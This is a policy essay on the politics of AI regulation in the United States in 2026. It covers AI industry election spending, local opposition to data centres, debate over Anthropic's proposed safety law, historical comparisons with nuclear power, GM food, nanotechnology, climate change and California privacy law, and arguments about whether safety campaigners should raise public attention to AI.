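Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. They became much more cautious after the primaries. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked the data-centre build-out.

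In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. But Republicans lost control of Congress that night for many reasons, so these defeats don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates.

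A super PAC can still report a high success rate by choosing easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and in 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was 91% (84 of 92), but its rate in competitive races was about what would be expected by chance.

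Spending on safe seats may not be a waste, because it rewards allies who will certainly be in Congress next year. When a committee later considers how to define a "frontier model", a few of its members may feel grateful to the people who advertised for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was right that it wasn't working as a way to choose winners, but whether it helps donors get meetings won't be clear until the new Congress writes laws, and may not be clear even then.

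### Data centres, where voters did mobilise

Local opponents of data centres were winning long before the midterms. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. It found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. In the next three months, it counted another $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects.

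These totals somewhat overstate what the protesters achieved. They are based on the values developers announced, which are often optimistic, and most of the first $64 billion was only delayed. Some projects would have stalled anyway for lack of power or customers. Even so, no petition or march about AI risk has stopped anything on a comparable scale.

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and went against the industry on 40 of them (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance, for instance, banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned them outright. Places where residents were already angry are more likely to hold such a vote, so these results overstate national opposition. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University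 found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Candidates for higher office also campaigned on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won, although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) recounts that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico had called for an end to the sales-tax exemption for data centres, which may cost the state a projected $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had demanded a moratorium. But in Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had attacked him for not opposing a huge proposed data centre.

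Tax breaks for data centres stopped being what Wilson called client politics when rising electricity bills, noise and water use gave people a reason to notice them. The companies still had lobbyists and expertise, but a county commissioner facing a hall full of residents doesn't need either to see that votes are at stake.

None of this gave voters a view on how companies should test their models. The reasons people gave, according to Trapnell, were water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid. A town that bans a 25-megawatt building has not expressed an opinion on AI safety law, although Claypool's mention of systems that might "kill us all" suggests that some opponents connect the two.

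### When company leaders asked for limits

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the government should require tests of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

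Republican leaders answered that the companies could do this by themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said developers were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders reported that Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" and to stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had started the September alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

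Sacks's reply has some merit, since nothing obliges Anthropic to train its next model as fast as it can. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. In the same week, House leaders scheduled a vote on a bill about who pays for electricity substations. Saunders contrasts the two decisions, and the difference is consistent with the polls. Voters had been complaining about their electricity bills, and few had asked their representatives to slow AI research.

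In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements:

1. compulsory risk assessments
2. independent testing and audits
3. outside evaluators working inside the companies
4. a speed limit on using AI to develop better AI
5. measures to pace the most advanced development in general.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In the same round of announcements, OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems.

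Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Many people who want regulation share that suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that "capture" is the wrong word, because an industry captures rules that someone else made to restrain it, and these companies are creating the rules themselves.

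### Testing the capture charge

The economic argument behind the charge is sound but limited. If a safety law cost every company it covered $20 million a year in tests and audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it didn't improve safety.

The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing those that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes. Sacks replied in October that an "Anthropic-written" bill was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would eventually cover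 most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks is right that a fixed computing threshold covers more companies over time. If training a model with 10^25 operations cost $30 million today and the price fell by a third every year, it would cost about $4 million after five years, which many start-ups could afford. The EU uses this threshold, while California's SB 53 uses one ten times higher and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Congress could add the same revenue test with a one-sentence amendment. The charge of regulatory capture would look much stronger if Anthropic opposed that amendment, and the objection about start-ups would mostly disappear if Anthropic accepted it.

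The proposed speed limit would also hold back the leading companies. A developer that had just built a much stronger model would have to wait before using it, and a rival two months behind could use that time to catch up. But if the rival then had to wait as well, the companies might end up in the same order as before, which would suit whoever was ahead.

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's three-part test of capture to Anthropic's proposal. The December 2025 order against state AI laws also served a large part of the industry, so the same test should apply to it.

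| Part of the test | Anthropic's proposed safety law | The order against state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| What the public interest requires | Critics would have to say which models need testing and show that the law covers too many or too few | Critics would have to show that state laws protect people better than no rules would until Congress acts |
| Policy moved towards the industry | No, because Congress has not passed the law | To some extent, though the state laws remain in force until a court or Congress overrides them |
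| The industry intended it and helped to cause it | Anthropic openly wants the law, but its motive is in dispute and it has not yet succeeded | Several companies had lobbied for a ban, but Trump and Sacks already opposed strict rules |

Neither case fully qualifies as capture. A proposal can't be capture until it changes policy, so for now Sacks's accusation is a prediction. He may turn out to be right, but his opponents can make a similar prediction about the approach he helped build, which donors to Leading the Future spent tens of millions of dollars defending.

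Motives are hard to establish. Anthropic has voluntarily brought in outside evaluators, and Amodei has disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company interested only in keeping rivals out could have skipped both. OpenAI's position is more confusing, because its leaders were asking for limits while its president was one of the main donors to a network that fights them. A company can also believe both that its product is dangerous and that safety rules would hurt its competitors. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, accepts that such rules can protect large companies from competition, but argues that "Trust us, we ran evals" is no way to regulate models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

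The companies may also have less power to write their own law than either side assumes. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that in October, lawmakers and White House officials were describing AI leaders as a political liability. That probably makes it harder for a chief executive to get a whole bill through Congress but makes little difference to the engineers who will advise on its details.

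One such detail is how to pay the evaluators, a question on which few voters will ever have an opinion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework published alongside the June essay, calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access to models. An evaluator whose income depends on the developer it is judging would have a reason to be lenient, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings on their own securities. That incentive would be weaker if every developer paid a fee to a public body, which then assigned the evaluators.

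## Earlier technologies whose politics were set early or late

Early arrangements for a new technology can last for decades, but they tend to do badly once opponents organise against them. American nuclear policy lasted about twenty years and then collapsed. Genetically modified crops spread across the United States under rules that officials wrote when few people were paying attention, but in Europe new approvals stopped. Campaigners and officials prepared for a public backlash against nanotechnology that never came. Democrats and Republicans were once about equally worried about climate change, but they are now further apart on it than ever. California passed a privacy law in a few days in 2018, and it is still in force.

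### Nuclear power

Until 1954 atomic energy was a government monopoly in the United States. Congress then opened it to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate it. The official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to fear of falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, since the country had no urgent need for the electricity. The power companies were hesitant. After General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor unless the government provided accident insurance, Congress in 1957 offered $500 million of coverage on top of the $60 million that private insurers would provide.

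The commission could largely act as it chose in these years. In 1956 its own safety advisers reported that they didn't know enough to be sure that a new type of reactor, planned for a site within thirty miles of Detroit, would be safe. The commissioners approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the company settled the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. The few polls from the time showed strong public support for nuclear power, and press coverage was very favorable.

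The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power the main case in their theory of how policy monopolies rise and fall. In a policy monopoly, a small group of officials and interest groups controls an area of policy, and a favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to interfere. This resembles quiet politics, but Baumgartner and Jones were more interested in how it ends. Opponents who lose in one place look for another, such as a court, a state government or a different committee of Congress. If they win there, the issue gets more attention and its image gets worse, which brings in more opponents. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes the result as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of drastic change.

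Nuclear power's image began to change in the late 1950s, when scientists argued in public about fallout from weapons tests and people became more anxious about radiation in general. The industry then grew very fast, with power companies ordering 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many far larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, and its regulatory staff by about 50%. Environmentalists, who had been ambivalent about nuclear power, turned against it after a dispute over the hot water that plants released into rivers and lakes.

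The worst trouble was over emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the reactor core. The test equipment was very unlike a real reactor, so the results were far from conclusive. But the commission tried to keep them from the public and even from its supporters in Congress, and when the news came out, it seemed to confirm critics' charge that the agency put promoting nuclear power before safety.

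Those critics could intervene through public hearings. Senator Clinton Anderson had attached a requirement for hearings on reactor applications to the 1957 insurance law. The commission disliked the requirement but accepted it rather than risk losing the insurance. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes how Daniel Ford, who was teaching himself about reactors in the spring of 1971, came across an official notice giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on a new plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. The press had ignored the notice. Ford worked to get a hearing, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, then two years old, entered the case. That July a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was making a "mockery" of a new environmental law. In October 1974 a new law split the commission in two and gave regulation to a separate agency (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

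Most of the public was slower to turn against nuclear power. In 1971, 58% of Americans still said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which came to symbolize the dangers of nuclear power, happened eight years later. By Cairney's account, nobody commissioned another American plant after 1977, so the accident can't have started the decline. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed heavily, and it is hard to say how many of the cancelled plants would have gone ahead if nobody had objected.

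The reactors that the early promoters built kept running despite the backlash. The backlash also had less effect in France, which went on building. Delmas and Heiman, in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, attribute the difference between France and the United States to their institutions. French opponents had fewer courts and local authorities to turn to. Nuclear power's image of danger has also faded. In March 2025, Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, and a year later the share who wanted more emphasis on it reached a record 46%, though Gallup also found that most people still didn't want a plant near them.

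### Genetically modified food

American officials settled the main questions about GM food before most shoppers had heard of it. In 1986 the White House decided that existing agencies would regulate biotechnology under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said that most GM foods would need no special approval or label. By about 2000, GM varieties made up over half of American soybeans, a quarter of corn and more than 70% of cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Worldwide plantings of GM crops rose from 4 million acres in 1996 to over 100 million in 2000.

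Europe had rules early too. From 1990 companies could apply for approval of each GM crop, and several were approved. But in March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived that autumn. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, describes intense controversies over GM food in several countries at almost the same time. In Britain, some newspapers campaigned openly, and a UK Parliament study of coverage in the first half of 1999 tracked how often articles on GM food also mentioned BSE.

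European governments stopped approving new GM products, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that an effective moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 (GMWatch, *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report*, 2006). A survey across the European Union in November 1999 found widespread and growing opposition to GM food, while attitudes to medical uses of the same science remained positive (Allum, Bauer and colleagues, *Biotechnology and the European public*).

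*Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of American and European polls, finds some differences in opinion but calls the link between public opinion and the trade dispute tenuous. It puts more weight on interest groups with something to gain than on the explanation that BSE destroyed Europeans' trust in food regulators and their governments then followed the voters. The two explanations fit together reasonably well. Campaigners had a far more receptive audience after BSE, and few European farmers were growing GM crops, so hardly anyone there would lose a harvest if approvals stopped, whereas a ban in the United States would have hit thousands of farms.

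The American arrangement has mostly held. Labelling became a political issue in the 2010s, and in 2016 Congress passed a national disclosure law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont. This late public attention led to a labelling requirement but no new restrictions on the crops themselves.

Opponents of GM food in Europe and of nuclear power in America could stop the next approval without having to repeal anything, because each new crop and each new reactor needed its own official decision. American food regulators had given up most such decisions in 1992, so opponents of GM food there had much less to block.

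### Nanotechnology

The people who prepared for a backlash against nanotechnology had GM food in mind. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. The same year Congress passed a law that funded nanotechnology and called for research on its social effects and for public discussion. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, co-wrote a report on the risks. The European Union later required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics.

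Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan for *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (2009). Many respondents knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, and about 44% were unsure whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Among the rest, people who saw greater benefits outnumbered those who saw greater risks by about three to one, or roughly 42% to 14% of all respondents. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* reports that the researchers stressed that those judgements might easily change. Satterfield said in *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009) that they "could go either way".

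In the end, little came of them. The early research and consultation may have prevented trouble, but it is at least as likely that there was none to prevent, since no nanotechnology accident ever made big news. Nanotechnology is also hard to oppose as a whole, because the label covers sunscreens, computer chips, tennis rackets and many other things that people have no particular reason to think of together. Still, a dispute was possible, since the experiments described earlier found that people with different values disagreed about nanotechnology once they had read about its risks and benefits. Nothing has yet tested whether the early preparation works.

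### Climate change in the United States

Climate change is the case in which early agreement between the parties broke down most completely. Dunlap points out in *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 analysis for Gallup, that Richard Nixon signed several major environmental laws passed by a Democratic Congress. Until the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want higher environmental spending. Scientists and environmental groups brought global warming to politicians' attention in the 1980s, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a UN climate treaty that contained no binding cuts in emissions.

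The table combines Dunlap's figures with those in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, from March 2026.

| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 point |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
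| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |

The first poll was taken in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required rich countries to cut their emissions. Fossil-fuel companies and other industries had been funding opposition to such limits since 1989 through a lobby called the Global Climate Coalition. Around the time of Kyoto, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began attacking the evidence for warming and the proposals to reduce it. Dunlap thinks Republican politicians took up this scepticism first and their voters followed.

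Ignorance of what scientists thought can't explain the split. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who said most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39% to 56%. Over the same years, the share who believed its effects had begun fell from 47% to 41%, and the share who thought the news exaggerated it rose from 34% to 59%. In Zaller's terms, more of them had received the message and fewer accepted it. McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that more educated Democrats tended to show greater belief in global warming and concern about it, but that among Republicans this relationship was weaker or even reversed.

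A party leader who wanted action did not undo this. In 2008 John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, and Barack Obama held nearly identical positions on climate change, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale told Axios (2018) that Republican belief in climate change peaked during McCain's campaign and then dropped by 14% by 2010. Gallup's figures had already fallen by March 2008, so the two series differ on the timing, perhaps because the questions differ. Part of the widening gap may come from people changing party. If Republicans who worried about the climate became independents, belief among the remaining Republicans would fall without anyone changing their mind. Surveys that sample different people each time can't rule that out.

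The early agreement was mostly sentiment, and it came before anyone had asked Americans to pay for much. It began to weaken when a treaty with real costs appeared, which roughly fits Downs's third stage. The party division that replaced this agreement has lasted nearly thirty years.

### Privacy in California, and Kingdon's policy window

California's privacy law began when a Google engineer told Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, that Americans would be horrified if they knew how much the company knew about them. In 2017, pressure from technology companies stalled a privacy bill in the state legislature. Mactaggart spent $3.2 million to get his own privacy measure on the ballot, where voters could pass it directly (CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about*). He later told a Senate committee that people can't control their data unless they know what companies have collected,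 and the measure gave them a right to find out (Mactaggart (2018), in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*).

Facebook gave money to the opposing campaign in February 2018. In March, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. By April Facebook had dropped its opposition, CIO Dive reports. Mactaggart's campaign collected 625,000 signatures, far more than it needed (IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018)). The measure qualified for the ballot on 25 June, and Mactaggart had until 28 June to withdraw it (Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*). He had agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law. The legislature passed one by votes of 36–0 and 69–0, a few hours before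 the deadline (IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018)).

The political scientist John Kingdon had described this sort of moment, which he called a policy window, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, the problems that worry officials, the proposals specialists have been working on, and the political mood develop more or less separately. Occasionally all three line up, and for a short time a law can pass. The window may close within weeks, as attention moves on or politicians decide they have done enough, so there is seldom time to write a good proposal after it opens. People who have one ready can attach it to whatever problem has just come up.

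In California, the scandal drew attention to the problem and Mactaggart had a proposal, but the political pressure came from the ballot. Legislators had let a privacy bill die the year before, so a draft alone was clearly not enough. This time, if they did nothing, voters might well pass a stricter version. The Register's *Google weeps as its home state of California passes its own GDPR* (2018) explains that the companies preferred a bill because legislators can amend an ordinary law far more easily than one that voters have passed. Since legislators were choosing between two versions of the law, their unanimous votes are weak evidence of how many of them liked it.

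The companies got a good deal in return. The new law let people sue over data breaches for up to $750 per violation, while the ballot measure would have allowed up to five times as much, Fortune (2018) reported. The American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch said the law "utterly fails" to provide the protection people wanted (Common Dreams' *Promising Bellwether or Utter Failure* (2018)). Legislators soon published a first set of amendments, and IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* predicted many more. Companies could be expected to do well at this quiet stage. But Mactaggart went back to the ballot in 2020 with a stronger measure, which 56% of voters approved. It set up a privacy agency and made the law harder to weaken. He could still use the threat that had produced the law, a ballot measure, which most campaigners in most states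 and countries could not count on.

### Comparing the five

| Case | Who acted early | What they fixed | What raised attention later | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Atomic Energy Commission, Congress, reactor makers | One agency to promote and regulate, with government insurance | Fallout, hot water, cooling tests, then Three Mile Island | For about 20 years, and the reactors outlasted it |
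| GM food | Seed companies and officials | US: existing laws, no special approval for most foods. EU: approval crop by crop | BSE and press campaigns in Europe, labelling in the US | US: mostly. EU: no |
| Nanotechnology | Officials, scientists, a few campaigners | Research on social effects and some labelling | Very little | Yes, but untested |
| Climate change, US | Scientists, environmental groups, the first President Bush | A treaty without binding cuts, and broad agreement | Kyoto and organised doubt | No |
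| Privacy, California | Mactaggart and two friends | The text of a ballot measure | Cambridge Analytica | Yes, and voters strengthened it |

In this table, reactors, planted fields and laws that are hard to amend last longer than public goodwill. The pattern is plausible, but five cases chosen with hindsight can't establish it. People remember nuclear power and GM food because the public fought over them. Suppose officials and companies settle 100 technical issues early, and 80 of the settlements hold without ever attracting attention, while half of the other 20 collapse. A historian who studied only the 20 famous ones would conclude that early settlements fail half the time, when the true figure is one in ten.

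Baumgartner and Jones had the same difficulty. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their outline of the book, they say it is about how powerful economic interests "can be defeated", and their eight issues include tobacco and pesticides as well as nuclear power. Cases picked to show how industries lose can't also show how often they lose. Jones and Baumgartner later tried to address this with about 3,300 yearly changes in US federal budget categories. Cairney explains that most were tiny but 75 were increases of more than 160%, whereas a normal bell curve would have led them to expect perhaps 15 or 20 extreme values of any kind. So sudden jumps do happen well beyond the famous cases, but these were only about 2% of the total, and a large budget increase doesn't show that an industry has lost control of its regulator.

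### Where AI differs

About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day. People didn't use nuclear reactors directly, and most who ate GM soya neither knew nor chose it. Chatbot users can compare some of what campaigners and companies tell them with their own experience, at least about what a chatbot does in front of them. They would also notice if a rule took chatbots away. Of the five cases, privacy is the most similar in this respect, since most Americans were on Facebook in 2018 and most of them stayed. They wanted rules for a product they meant to keep using, while opponents of GM food wanted supermarkets to stop selling it.

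Nuclear power and nanotechnology both began with public goodwill, or at least little hostility. The Atomic Energy Commission had years of friendly press in which to strengthen its position. AI companies have had no such period since public concern jumped in 2023. Local feeling is worse than it was for nuclear power at a similar stage. In 1971, 58% of respondents would have accepted a reactor, whereas Gallup finds that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans strongly oppose one. The questions differ, but only a very large difference in wording could account for the gap.

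AI also changes much faster. A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, while the leading AI companies release new models every few months. If a law required approval for each model, opponents would have several chances a year to stop the next one, as they had with GM crops in Europe. A company can switch off an already released model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them.

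## Arguments for and against campaigning while salience is low

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to make voters care about AI now or to settle as much policy as they can before voters start to care. Supporters of early campaigns expect companies to write the rules if nobody else gets involved. Critics, many of them just as worried about AI, think a campaign can start a public dispute without being able to control the law that results. Both sides have some evidence. Public pressure has stopped data centre projects and helped to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, but it has done much less to produce detailed safety rules.

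### Three strategies

"Campaigning early" can mean raising mass attention, persuading policymakers directly, or preparing proposals for a later policy window. An argument against one of these often does not apply to the other two. PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to building more powerful models, mostly tries to raise mass attention.

| Strategy | Example | What it needs from voters now | What remains if attention never comes |
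|---|---|---|---|
| Raise mass attention | PauseAI's marches | Enough worry to affect votes | Members and local groups |
| Persuade policymakers directly | ControlAI's briefings | Nothing | Officials who know the subject, until they leave office |
| Prepare proposals for a later window | A think tank's draft bill | Nothing | A draft, which goes out of date |

*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes ControlAI's method as a simple pipeline in which it first gets people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, and then gives them information. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. If all 112 had been briefed, nearly three in four of those briefed backed it, though lawmakers who answer a cold email about extinction are probably more open to the subject than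 those who don't.

Most people working on AI safety used to avoid talking to the public about it. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, recalls in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that they expected that the subject would make no impression on ordinary people and that politicians would think they were crazy. Polls taken after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 showed wide support for a pause, and Elmore began working on a pause that spring.

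In September 2023 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate on pausing AI development; *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. None would defend the six-month pause in the open letter, although many had signed it. Alexander thought the letter was such a weak compromise that no one really supported it. Mass campaigns often have this problem, because a demand vague enough to attract thousands of signatures is too vague for a legislator to turn into a law.

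Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the fullest argument against mass campaigns in his essay *Seductive Salience* (2026). He warns against raising the salience of AI on purpose, but strongly recommends preparing proposals.

### Reasons to start early

Elmore argued in 2023 that voters would hear about AI regardless of what safety groups did. If those groups stayed out of the public argument, voters would hear about it from companies, or from politicians with other aims. Elmore also argued that whoever defined the issue first would make some policies seem normal and others extreme.

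The experiments on first impressions suggest that this advantage is real but short-lived unless people keep hearing the same message. Someone else has probably already gained it at national level. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview with Leicht, ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider says that four or five years ago he would not have expected people to fear data centres. He calls the concern about their water use "fake". Whether or not he is right, residents made AI a local political issue without a safety group first telling them what it was about. Safety groups may still be able to speak first on questions that few people have considered, such as who should license powerful models.

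Some campaigners try to attach AI to issues that voters already rank highly. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, connects AI to jobs, children's safety and energy bills. It calls AI a "top-of-mind issue", citing polls in which most people say that AI is moving too fast or that they oppose local data centres, but those polls measure opinion rather than salience. Mentioning AI in a speech about the cost of living is more likely to work than building a campaign around it, and most of the guide's advice takes the first approach.

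Another argument is that companies will write the rules unless voters are paying attention. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. themayadecline, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, adds in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026) that any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so campaigners should not expect even the friendlier companies to support it.

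Leicht replies that AI is not like tobacco, where small campaign groups with few allies in government faced a rich industry. He says AI safety has plenty of money, people in Washington and policymakers who will listen. He is right about the access, as the fellows in congressional offices show. But access without voters' support can produce fragile results, such as the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order.

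Bargaining also requires concessions. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* examines GAAIA, a federal bill that for three years would override state laws on developing AI models but not those on deploying them. Critics fear that it would also block some child-safety laws without replacing them, while some senior Republicans think it overrides too little. Leicht supports the bill because it would start to build the federal machinery that regulation needs. With many voters behind them, safety groups might have won federal rules without giving up state ones, but they might also have frightened off the Republicans and got nothing.

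Coalitions also take time to build. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA Forum, urges campaigners to go to town halls, unions and churches. A group that begins this work after a disaster will still be introducing itself while others are negotiating. Elmore similarly argued that because nobody knows how long it would take to win a pause, it would be risky to start at what looked like the last moment. Campaigners still have much of this work to do. Transformer reported that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white.

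People can agree that they dislike AI and still want quite different laws. Leicht says the coalition that defeated the ban on state AI laws began to show its divisions as soon as the question became what Congress should do. In the ChinaTalk interview, he imagines AI pushing unemployment to 10%. Workers would want companies to stop using AI agents, but many would have no strong view about AI research. Companies could then obey a ban on deployment and keep building stronger models for their own use, which is close to what people worried about loss of control fear most.

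Elmore replies that campaigners should supply the aim of a law and leave the wording to legislators and experts. That worked fairly well for Alastair Mactaggart's privacy law in California, but few campaigns have a ballot measure to fall back on once drafting starts.

The last argument for starting early is that a catastrophe may come before the public pays much attention. Leicht agrees that it may. He told ChinaTalk that the most frightening loss-of-control scenarios would be so catastrophic that governments must act before they happen, and that he sees few ways for smaller, non-fatal warnings to build up gradually. Elmore concludes that somebody has to alert the public now, whereas Leicht concludes that officials should act without waiting for the public, and he thinks enough of them are worried to make this possible.

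### Leicht's argument against raising salience

*Seductive Salience* makes its case in roughly five steps:

1. Voters will see that AI matters, from headlines, share prices and new data centres, well before they can see what it is doing. Benefits such as faster drug discovery are hard to trace to AI, while a round of layoffs is easy to notice.
2. People will therefore connect AI with things they already resent. Once AI job losses become a political subject, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it.
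3. Politicians will take up AI when it helps them to make their usual case. An opponent of big business will present it as a story about corporations.
4. The fate of an AI bill will then depend on prices, jobs and the popularity of its sponsors more than on its quality.
5. This matters most when a law has to be precise, because a slightly wrong version may do more harm than no law.

Leicht wants only some AI issues kept quiet. He says large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs will never pass without public pressure, and that public anger works well for blocking things, since angry people needn't agree on an alternative. He thinks laws on the most powerful models are different, because a heavy-handed rule on releasing them could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders have less influence over them. He also thinks international treaties need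 long, careful negotiation that popular demands would disrupt.

Leicht advises people to prepare for public attention where it is coming anyway. Someone who wants better labour policy should spend less time warning of a jobs crisis and more time talking to the politicians who will exploit one. They could explain, for example, that a higher corporate income tax would be better policy than a "token tax" on the text that AI models process, and just as popular. Leicht suggests that companies prepare too, by admitting that some workers will lose out and by supporting generous but temporary welfare payments, both of which are easy to do before anyone is paying attention.

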